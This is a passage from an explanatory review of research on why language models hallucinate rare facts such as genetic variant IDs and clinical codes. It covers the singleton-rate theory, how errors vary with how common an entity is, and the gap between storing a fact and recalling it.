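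The bound is tight for questions about genes, weaker for questions about chromosomes, and uninformative for yes-or-no questions about harm. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

Real training text also violates the assumptions that statements are independent and correct. Supplementary tables list thousands of variants in one document, and copies of the same database record may appear on several websites. Some statements are wrong, such as the ClinVar comment that mislabels the Parkinson's variant as rs6025. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to raise hallucination rates above their bound. Kalai and Vempala say other complications, such as several facts in one document, could lower the rates.

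The theorem also weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so famous variants count for much more than obscure ones. Lu and Cosgun instead sampled variants at random from ClinVar, giving every entry the same chance of selection. A singleton rate of 20% or 30% would therefore be compatible with the failure rate of more than 98% that they found, but you couldn't predict that failure rate from it.

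Calculating the singleton rate for rsIDs would require a model's training text, which developers of leading models rarely release. The closest substitute is *PGxMine*, a text-mining project for the pharmacogenetics database PharmGKB. It found 19,930 mentions of links between genetic variants and drugs in 7,170 papers. These covered 6,099 distinct links, 75.6% of which appeared in only one paper.

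That 75.6% is a share of distinct facts, like the 60% in the ten-statement example, and amounts to about 4,600 links. Even if each had only one mention, they would make up 23% of all mentions, and the true figure is lower if papers repeat their own findings. But researchers have studied variants that affect drugs far more than most, so the rate for rsIDs in general could well be higher.

### Why hallucination isn't inevitable

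All of this concerns base models, which have only been pretrained. Post-training then turns them into assistants and can change how they handle uncertainty.

A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". A geneticist could do the same with a table of verified rsIDs. Such a system doesn't contradict the theorem, because it isn't built to match the distribution of its training text. Its δ is large, so the theorem's lower bound no longer guarantees errors.

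Post-training makes real models somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Miscalibration doesn't guarantee that a model avoids false answers, though, since a model that assigns 100% probability to a wrong gene is also miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing that remains after post-training to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

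The theorem also doesn't cover facts that appear many times. If the training text often pairs rs34637584 with LRRK2, the theorem doesn't explain why GPT-4o placed the variant in PTEN.

### Experiments with the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A bigram model can hallucinate by splicing records together. If two films have the same director, it may start with one film and finish with the other's genre and year.

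As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The increase was only half as steep as the bound would require of a perfectly calibrated model, but miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied too much between models for the bound to be used to predict hallucination rates.

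The next experiment kept the singleton rate fixed and made the models miscalibrated on purpose by counting some training records an extra time. In some cases, counting 312 of 5,000 training records (about 6%) a second time cut hallucination by half. Repeating every record removed the effect because it left the records' relative frequencies unchanged.

They also fine-tuned (trained further) four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. With fewer singletons, the models again hallucinated less, and they learned faster. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%.

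The paper's headline figure of 40% doesn't hold for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8% to 10%. All four models are tiny by current standards, and the paper's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who had an obvious interest in the outcome.

The benefit is even smaller for someone asking about a rare variant. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models wrote freely. When they asked T5-Small for particular facts, late repetition left its accuracy roughly unchanged, while ordinary training continued to improve it slowly. When writing freely, the model made fewer false statements because it kept more to facts it was confident about, but it can't do that when the user has already chosen the rsID.

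### Correct guesses about unseen facts

A statement that goes beyond the training text can also be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argued in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a high singleton rate gives a model more room for both correct new predictions and hallucinations.

Under Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Nearly all are false, so a guess has almost no chance of being correct. This is roughly right for guessing which gene an unfamiliar rsID belongs to. In chemistry, however, known compounds make some new formulas much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the plausible but unsettled candidates the frontier, and assume that each has a probability between α and β of being true.

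Some hallucination is then the price of discovery. If a model's guesses on the frontier are right half the time, it makes one discovery for every hallucination there. At 10%, it makes one for every nine. The expected share of discoveries in the model's output has both a ceiling and a floor:

ceiling = β × (singleton rate + miscalibration + a sampling term)

floor = α × (1 − ρ) × (singleton rate − miscalibration − two small terms)

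Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. For rsIDs and genes, ρ would be close to 1 and the floor would be close to zero.

The team tested this with two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model had to give an exact chemical formula from a set of elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. It trained on a November 2024 database snapshot and was tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. In the genomics task, a model had to find the single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce specified changes in gene-regulating activity in three human cell lines. The test examples for this task were a random held-out portion of an existing dataset.

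The researchers built training sets of equal size with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. They defined singletons more loosely than Kalai and Vempala did. A material counted as a singleton if no other training example had the same set of elements, and a DNA sequence counted as a singleton if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other sequence.

More singletons led to more correct answers in both tasks and for both models. On the materials task, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of test materials at a singleton rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%, so most of the gain came from raising the rate above 50%. The gain was almost the same when the model didn't receive the crystal structure (6.7 points instead of 6.5).

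Greater variety in the training data could have explained the trend, so the team also compared training sets with the same number of element combinations. Each set had 10,000 examples from 5,000 combinations. At a singleton rate of 0%, every combination had two examples. At 40%, 4,000 combinations had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each. Discovery still increased with the singleton rate.

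These are discoveries in a limited sense, because the model had to recover an answer that scientists had already recorded. The test may also have missed some good proposals, since a different material that met the same requirements received no credit.

Uzunoglu and colleagues found the trade-off with hallucination when they tested gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the same 2024 snapshot as the training data. With more singletons, the model produced more correct new formulas but also more false ones. On the 2025 materials, 98% to 99% of the model's output was outside its training set at every singleton rate, which left almost no room for more unseen output. Additional singletons instead replaced some false formulas with correct new ones.

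Repeating training data reduced hallucination in some of Miao and Kearns's experiments, but it can also reduce discoveries. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage materials data three or five times instead of once, its miscalibration grew with the singleton rate and the benefit of singletons disappeared. Extra passes helped at low singleton rates, but a single pass worked best at high ones. Repetition may therefore work better for pairs of rsIDs and genes, where a guess is almost never a discovery, than for data with patterns a model can extend. Neither team tested a mixture of the two kinds of data.

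## Do errors fall as an entity becomes more common?

Errors usually fall as an entity becomes more common. Language models make fewer errors about rivers, papers and genes that people write about often, and the same is true of some database codes. The pattern has held from the models of 2023 to GPT-5. However, one study of clinical codes found almost no such effect, probably because of what its researchers counted.

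The singleton theorem doesn't show how much more reliable a model becomes when a fact appears ten or a thousand times.

Two papers from 2023 did much to establish that errors fall as an entity becomes more common. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when the pretraining text contained more relevant documents (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*). Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that models knew more about popular entities (*When Not to Trust Language Models*).

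Kandpal and colleagues could count documents because they had access to training text. Most later researchers didn't, so they used stand-ins such as page views, citations or search results. Tests have also expanded from short answers to whole paragraphs, and models have improved enough that a gap found in 2023 might have closed by now.

### Rivers, disasters and cars

The gap in errors between common and rare entities persisted in GPT-5. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and two much smaller open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. It ranked the items in each class by their English Wikipedia page views in 2024, then divided each class into three tiers with equal total views. The top tier for rivers contains only 81 of the 1,000 because a few famous rivers attract so many readers.

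Each model wrote a description of every item. A program split the descriptions into separate claims, usually 25 to 30 per item, and checked each claim against the item's Wikipedia page. A second check also used other Wikipedia pages found through a search. The table gives the share of GPT-5's claims that the program could confirm.

| Subject | Pages used for checking | Most viewed | Middle | Least viewed |
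|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Own page | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Rivers | Own page and search results | 66% | 60% | 53% |
| Disasters | Own page | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Disasters | Own page and search results | 76% | 72% | 62% |
| Cars | Own page | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Cars | Own page and search results | 67% | 64% | 59% |

The share of claims confirmed falls in every row with each step from the most viewed tier to the least viewed. The small models had lower shares and usually larger drops. The program confirmed 58% of Llama's claims about the most viewed rivers and 25% of its claims about the least viewed when it used the river's own page as evidence.

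The size of the gap is uncertain, because the program counts a claim as wrong if it can't find support in Wikipedia. Obscure rivers tend to have short pages, so true claims about them are more likely to be marked wrong. Adding search results roughly halved GPT-5's gap between the top and bottom tiers, but mainly by lowering the scores at the top. More evidence can't make a true claim false, so many of those drops are probably checking errors. The program reads only the five paragraphs that best match a claim, and paragraphs from the added pages may have displaced the ones that supported it.

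The team also compared the river lengths in the models' answers with those in Wikidata, a public database, which avoids the problem of short pages. Llama's average error was 7% of the river's length for the most viewed rivers, 11% for the middle tier and 63% for the least viewed. GPT-5's errors were 10%, 4% and 17%, so it did worst on the least viewed rivers but best on the middle tier. GPT-5 gave a checkable length for 420 of the least viewed rivers, compared with 507 for Qwen, perhaps because GPT-5 left out uncertain lengths.

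Some errors about obscure rivers may come from shared names, since English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. An rsID doesn't have this problem.

Page views are a rough guide to what a model has read. Braslavski and colleagues found that views of English and Chinese pages correlated at about 0.6 for rivers and cars but only 0.16 for disasters (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship). They warn that different measures of popularity aren't interchangeable.

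In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 7,917 names from real conversations with chatbots and found that 52% had no Wikipedia page. They estimated each name's rarity from its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. They calculated it with Llama 3 8B, using only the name as text. Models without web search scored much lower on rarer names.

That drop partly reflects refusals, because a model got credit only if every claim about an entity was right and scored zero if it declined to answer. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, declined for 27% of all the names. Perplexity would also be a poor measure of how common an identifier is. The digits of an rsID are hard to predict even if thousands of papers mention it, while an invented name made of ordinary words may look familiar.

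### Papers and their citations

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know who wrote a paper, which is closer to knowing an rsID's gene. A paper's title gives few clues about who wrote it, so a model mostly has to remember the authors. The team gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked for the authors. They chose the papers to cover 13 citation levels, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096.

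The main error rate counts both invented and missing authors. Suppose Smith and Jones wrote a paper and the model answers "Smith and Lee". Lee is invented and Jones is missing, so two of the three names count as errors, and the error rate is 67%.

For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The rate of invented names alone also fell as citations rose. Most papers are near the high-error end of this range. The sample came from 1.92 million papers, which had a median of seven citations, and 37% of them had no more than two.

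Language models make errors less often on papers with more citations, but citation counts don't reliably predict whether a model will fail on a particular paper. Across the 24 combinations of field and model, the correlation between a paper's citations and its error rate ranged from −0.23 to −0.55. In a statistical model that controlled for the number of authors, title length, year and field, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%. At that rate, a paper with a 90% chance of error would still have an 85% chance with twice as many citations, so it takes many doublings to make a language model reliable.

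The team checked whether citation counts track how often a paper appears in training text. For a separate sample of 6,048 papers, they counted Google results for each title and its authors. They also searched two open collections of training text, RedPajama and one used for the OLMo 2 model, for each title together with the first author's name. All three counts generally rose with citations. Papers with four or fewer citations hardly appeared in the two collections.

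Zhong, Yirga and colleagues nonetheless preferred citation counts to Google result counts and counts from the open collections. Google returned 49.3 million results for "Is this tragic or comic", a paper with no citations, because its short title matches unrelated pages. The team saw a clear trend only after dropping the papers with the most results at each citation level. The counts from the open collections depended on details such as capital letters and punctuation. Citation counts are more stable, but the team collected them in September 2025, so they may include citations that appeared after a model's training ended.

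The models in this test also had no option to say "I don't know". Their error rates for little-cited papers therefore show how little they could recall, and may overstate how often an ordinary chatbot would invent authors.

### Little-studied genes and rare diseases

Two biology studies seem to conflict on whether rarity matters. In *SciHorizon-GENE*, models did substantially better on well-studied genes than on little-studied ones in all three multiple-choice tasks used for the comparison. The little-studied genes, which few papers mention, were those with symbols starting with "LOC", a placeholder for predicted genes that don't yet have a standard name.

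In this comparison, the less-studied genes also have less informative symbols. A LOC symbol is just a prefix and a number, while an ordinary gene symbol often hints at what the gene does. The researchers suggest that both the lack of literature and the lack of hints lowered accuracy, but their test can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would compare well-studied and little-studied genes that all have ordinary symbols.

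In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025), Groza, Marcello and colleagues found no drop in errors as diseases became more common. They asked six models for the main symptoms and causal genes of 10,892 diseases listed by Orphanet, a European rare-disease database. For a typical disease, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 64% of the known causal genes, GPT-4o named 61%, and four open models named between 35% and 50%.

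The models did much worse on symptoms. We can compare a model's list with the database's using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of symptoms on both lists by the number on either. The median was below 0.10 for all six models. For two lists of 15 symptoms, an index that low means they share at most two. A more lenient score, which gives credit for related symptoms, was about 0.55 for the two commercial models and 0.40 for the others.

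Neither score correlated meaningfully with how common the disease is. Models did about as well on some ultra-rare conditions, such as pseudopseudohypoparathyroidism, as on much more common ones, such as tuberous sclerosis. Groza, Marcello and colleagues conclude that models don't merely reflect how often things appear on the web.

Their data don't support such a broad conclusion, because they measured how common a disease is among people, not in text. Progeria, for example, which makes children age prematurely, affects only a few hundred known patients, but journalists and researchers have written a great deal about it. The test also covered symptoms, which aren't arbitrary facts. A model can guess that a disease with "epileptic encephalopathy" in its name causes seizures. The team doesn't report the same test for genes, where guessing is harder.

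Models in the study agreed better with the databases on diseases that appear in both Orphanet and a second major collection than on diseases that appear only in Orphanet. This suggests that exposure matters, because diseases in two databases probably have more text written about them, although nobody counted how much.

### Codes and the web pages that mention them

*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models, all now old, by giving them the names of concepts from four vocabularies and asking for the database codes. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4, the best of the four models.

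| Vocabulary | What it covers | Concepts tested | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | Diseases and injuries | 11,494 | 37.5% |
| Gene Ontology | Functions of genes | 42,854 | 12.7% |
| Uberon | Animal anatomy | 15,543 | 1.3% |
| Wikidata | General knowledge | 30,000 | 0.7% |

To estimate how often a model had seen each code, the team searched Google for pages that contained both the code and the concept's name. This suits the task better than counting pages about the concept, because a model can't learn a code from a page that omits it. ICD-10 had the highest typical count, followed by the Gene Ontology, and GPT-4 did best on these two vocabularies.

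The team then sorted the Gene Ontology and ICD-10 codes into 50 groups, from the rarest online to the most common, and measured each model's accuracy in each group. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of web mentions. GPT-4 got every code right in some of the most common Gene Ontology groups and more than 80% right in some of the most common ICD-10 groups. Its overall accuracy was much lower because most codes are in the rare groups.

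The rank correlation between web mentions and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. A rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, regardless of how much it rises. These correlations were calculated from 50 group averages rather than individual codes. Averaging removes most of the luck in whether a model gets a particular code right, so the correlations are much higher than Zhong, Yirga and colleagues found for single papers.

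Web pages are only a stand-in for training text, so Bombieri and colleagues also looked at Pythia-12B, an open model whose training data included biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed. The number of PubMed pages that mentioned a Gene Ontology code alongside its name had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the web count and 0.87 with Pythia's accuracy. PubMed contained only 49 of Uberon's 15,543 codes, and Pythia got essentially all Uberon codes wrong.

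Wrong codes were also closer to the right ones for more common concepts, measured by how many characters someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them. For ICD-10, this number fell as web mentions rose, with rank correlations from −0.93 to −0.96 for all four models. The correlations were weaker for the Gene Ontology, where GPT-4's was too weak to distinguish from chance.

An identifier that is close to the correct one is still wrong, and may refer to something unrelated. GO:0060219, for a kind of cell development in the eye, differs by one digit from GO:0060519, for a process in the prostate. In ICD-10, related diseases have codes that start with the same characters, so a model can get part of a code right from the general type of disease, without having memorised the rest.

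Frequency can cause errors too. The three weaker models tended to repeat the codes of popular Gene Ontology concepts as wrong answers to other questions, but GPT-4 did not. So when a weaker model gives a well-known code for an obscure concept, the code's popularity isn't a sign that the answer is right.

None of this proves that frequency caused the accuracy, because common concepts may be easier in other ways, such as having simpler names. In controlled experiments by Miao and Kearns, models hallucinated less when fewer training facts appeared only once. This gives some support for a causal link, though the models were much smaller.

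### Why SNOMED CT codes don't fit the pattern

Born and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and two Claude models and found almost no relationship between how common a concept was and how often the models gave it a code that doesn't exist. They used the version of the test in which models received the phrases and only had to supply codes. To estimate how common each concept was, they counted how often their company's software found it in 100,000 discharge summaries.

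The correlation was −0.0386. With so much data, even a correlation this small is unlikely to be due to chance, but frequency accounted for only about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself made no detectable difference. Models were about as likely to invent a code for a misspelling or a one-off abbreviation as for a common phrase.

The phrases with the most invented codes included MCV, MCH and RDW, which are routine blood measurements. These terms appear constantly in hospital notes, so if frequency in those notes reduced errors, they should have been among the phrases with the fewest invented codes.

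The best explanation is that hospital notes rarely contain the codes. A doctor writes "MCV" and a number, not the SNOMED CT code for the measurement, so a model could read the abbreviation thousands of times without learning the code. GPT-5.2 gave the correct LOINC code for MCV, which suggests that it had learned that code better than the SNOMED CT one. This explanation is still an inference, because Born and colleagues didn't count how often SNOMED CT codes appear in training text.

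The study may also have missed an effect because it used Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data. This statistic works badly when a few concepts are extremely common and most are rare, as an invented example with 1,111 concepts shows.

| Number of concepts | Appearances of each in notes | Chance that the model invents a code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 40% |
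| 10 | 100 | 30% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20% |

Here frequency has a strong effect, because every tenfold increase makes an invented code 10 percentage points less likely. If a researcher knew the exact chance of an invented code for each concept, the Pearson correlation would be −0.46. But a researcher who tests each concept once sees only whether the code was invented. The randomness in those single results weakens the expected correlation to about −0.03, close to the published figure.

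A rank correlation over the single tests would be only about −0.07. But if the researcher first averaged the results in each row, as Bombieri and colleagues did with their 50 groups, it would be a perfect −1. The example doesn't prove that the SNOMED CT data contain such a trend, but it shows that a correlation of −0.04 can't rule one out. In the hospital data, concepts typically appeared only two or three times, so luck probably played a large part there too.

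Another possibility is that nearly all of SNOMED CT's hundreds of thousands of codes are rare in training text. If a model has hardly seen most of them, it makes little difference whether a concept appears in ten hospital notes or a thousand. Uberon may be an example, since even GPT-4 knew almost none of its codes. But this can't be the whole explanation for SNOMED CT, because Claude Opus 4.6 often matched the reference code and so must have learned many codes.

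Born and colleagues counted only codes that don't exist, which could also have affected their result. In the tests by Bombieri and colleagues, non-existent codes made up just 8% of GPT-4's wrong answers for the Gene Ontology and 30% for ICD-10, and the rest were real codes. If rarity mostly makes models choose the wrong real code, a count of non-existent codes would miss the effect. Born and colleagues don't report how accuracy changed with frequency, so we can't tell whether this happened with SNOMED CT.

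They found a slightly stronger relationship with how specific a concept is. SNOMED CT arranges its concepts from general to specific, and models invented codes a little more often for the specific ones (a correlation of 0.09 on average and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). They suggest that training text mentions general codes more often. If so, the frequency of the codes does matter, but this too is an inference, and the effect is small.

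A direct test would need a model with public training text, such as OLMo, which Bombieri and colleagues recommend for this kind of work. Researchers could count how often each SNOMED CT code appears near its name in that text, then compare the model's accuracy on rare and common codes. They could do the same for rsIDs, for example by counting the documents that mention the Parkinson's variant rs34637584 together with LRRK2.

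## Are rare facts missing from the model or only hard to recall?

The best models have usually stored even rare facts from Wikipedia, but often can't recall them when asked. Models probably never stored the facts about most variant IDs, although nobody has tested this directly. Reasoning or further training can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but a fact it never learned has to be supplied from outside the model.

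When GPT-4o placed rs34637584 in PTEN, it may never have learned that the variant is in LRRK2, or it may have learned this and failed to recall it. We can't determine which from the wrong answer alone, or from studies that only compare accuracy on popular and rare items.

### Two tests for one fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests storage and recall separately. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in the text where the fact probably first appeared in training. It counts the fact as known if the model can answer ordinary questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions.

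One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

| Test | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The start of the article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Encoding | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
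| Knowledge, direct | Only a question asking who the bassist was, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson |
| Knowledge, reverse | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with the three, in two wordings | Love and Money |

The model answers each question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. Passing either encoding test shows that the model has stored the fact, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions. The encoding tests don't allow reasoning (writing out intermediate text before answering), because the model might then work out the name from other facts.

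The full benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each, four of them multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues ran it on 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without reasoning, and collected more than 4 million answers. The table gives the share of facts in each category for five of the models.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, but not known even with reasoning | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Encoded and known directly |
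|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The remaining 1% or less are facts that a model hadn't encoded but got right after reasoning.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and the figure for GPT-5 was about 34%. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25% to 33%.) In Gemma 3, Google's family of smaller open models, size mainly helped with storage. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model, while the share encoded but not known rose.

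Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the scoring, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. GPT-5 met the full standard for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, and answered the two direct questions correctly for 83%. The remaining 17% still outnumber the facts it hadn't encoded, so failed recall is a bigger problem than missing facts by either measure, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

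### Rare facts in Wikipedia

The gap between popular and rare facts also came mostly from recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points.

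Out of every 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro had failed to store five or six and had stored about 35 that it couldn't directly recall. In the three smallest Gemma models, however, the recall gap was not substantially larger than the encoding gap.

### Asking in the other direction

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source article, but 74% when the question reversed that order.

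Calderon and colleagues see this as a recall problem, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They reason that a model couldn't recognise the right answer if it had never learned the link in that direction. But once "Love and Money" appears as an option, the model can use the fact in the direction it learned, from the band to the bassist. Recognising the band is therefore weak evidence that the model had stored a link from the bassist to the band.

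Experiments on smaller models suggest that models store a fact and its reverse separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as which fictional person directed a film, and tested them in reverse. Models with ordinary next-token training scored close to 0%. Training models to fill in hidden parts of the sentence raised the score, but only if they sometimes had to predict the name that came first. Even then, the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. That comparison used only 20 facts, and a further search for a link between the two could have missed a complicated one.

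Models can learn the logic of a relation, so their trouble recalling facts in reverse seems to come from word order. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. A model that had read "A is the father of B" could usually name B when asked for A's son, which keeps A before B. It did much worse when it had to start from B and produce A. Training on text in both orders reduced the problem.

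Recalling a variant's rsID from its name is a different task from recalling its gene from the rsID. Text such as "LRRK2 G2019S (rs34637584)" in a paper trains a model to produce the rsID after the name. A table with rsIDs in the first column and genes in the second trains it to produce the gene after the rsID. A model trained on the paper but not the table may fail to name the gene for rs34637584, even though the paper gives the two together.

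The tasks also differ in difficulty. Naming the gene for an rsID usually means choosing one of about 20,000 genes, while giving the rsID for a variant such as G2019S means choosing one of more than a billion numbers. A fair reverse question also has to name the exact variant, because "which rsID is in LRRK2?" has thousands of correct answers.

The best evidence on codes is the gap Pericharla and colleagues found between giving a term's code and naming the term from its code. For cell parts in the Gene Ontology, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about half, to 18.4%, when it started from the code. Word order may explain some of this, but exact-match scoring probably contributed too, since GPT-4o also did much worse at giving a protein's name from its gene symbol (59.7%) than the reverse (95.3%). In the published version of the study, they fine-tuned separate models for each direction, and going from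 code to term was still harder.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts, even though a question such as who plays bass in a band has no steps to work through. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, which suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall what it has already stored.

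Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for the improvement. One is the extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Adding more filler raised accuracy up to a point, then lowered it.

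The other reason is that related facts can lead to the answer. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got it right. It also answered correctly with reasoning turned off when it was given the list without the tenth king. Filler text of the same length didn't help.

However, the model may invent the related facts. On the first set of questions, answers were right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates these gaps, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared answers to the same question.

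This kind of reasoning has few related facts to draw on when the question is about an rsID. A model can work towards the tenth king of Nepal by listing the kings in order, but listing the rsIDs on either side of rs34637584 doesn't help it identify the variant's gene. If the model wrongly guesses PTEN early in its reasoning, it may then recall facts about PTEN that are true but irrelevant.

Developers can also train models to recall better. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't reason in the best way for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning improves this. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to improve answers given without reasoning. They rewarded three small open models for correct answers, then tested them on facts that weren't in this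 training. Accuracy on three question sets rose by about 27% on average, relative to the starting level. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46%.

Most of the gain came from answers that the models already produced occasionally. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions the model first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6% to 13% of those with none. The models started at 4% to 5% on a fourth set, SimpleQA, and didn't meaningfully improve. GPT-4o's score of under 2% on random ClinVar variants looks more like the starting scores on SimpleQA than those on the sets where training worked.

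### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence that it can store facts it doesn't state. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can try to read a likely answer from the middle layers before the model produces its output. Ruscio and Thompson did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) for eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions about people, books and other subjects.

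When the model failed by favouring a wrong first token, they checked whether its middle layers pointed more strongly to the first token of the correct answer than to those of up to eight other answers of the same type. Random guessing would succeed about one time in nine. Using three methods of reading the layers, they identified the correct token in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and method. One method, a small trained program, succeeded in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a version trained on random answers.

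Some failures still contained a trace of the correct answer, but the three methods often found it in different cases. All three found the correct token in only 10% to 16% of failures.

Ruscio and Thompson then strengthened the correct first token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. This made the model start correctly in 83% to 93% of the cases it had previously failed, but its full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. The method also can't be used as a fix, because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The first token would be even less informative for rsIDs, since they all start with the same two letters.

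### Does this carry over to variant IDs?

WikiProfile probably overstates how easily models store facts about variants. Many websites copy Wikipedia, and developers tend to include it in training text. Even its least viewed pages cover subjects that someone considered worth an article. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sources.

Most variant records are in database tables, and publications mention very few of the variants. According to Pericharla and colleagues, 40% to 50% of the codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology and the Gene Ontology also never appear in the biomedical literature. A model may still have read such codes in a database file, but it would have had few chances to learn them.

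The number of arbitrary facts could also be a problem. When Zhu and colleagues trained small models on 2,000 invented families, the best could answer over 95% of questions about people's jobs. With more than 100,000 families and a model of the same size, accuracy approached zero, even though the answers were in the training text. Deeper models did better. Because the team measured this by asking the models questions, they can't tell how often a model failed to store a fact and how often it failed to recall one.

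For most rsIDs, the main cause of errors is probably still that the model never encoded the fact, while trouble recalling it probably matters more for the few rsIDs that people write about often. This is an inference from how the records are published. The Parkinson's variant could be in either group, because papers often call it G2019S without giving the rsID.

An experiment on a model with public training text, such as OLMo, could settle the question. Researchers would choose rsIDs that appear with their genes in one, ten, a hundred or a thousand training documents. For each rsID, they would give the model the original passage or table row, cut off just before the gene, and check whether it names the right gene. They would then ask for the gene without context, and for the rsID of the exact variant, with and without reasoning.

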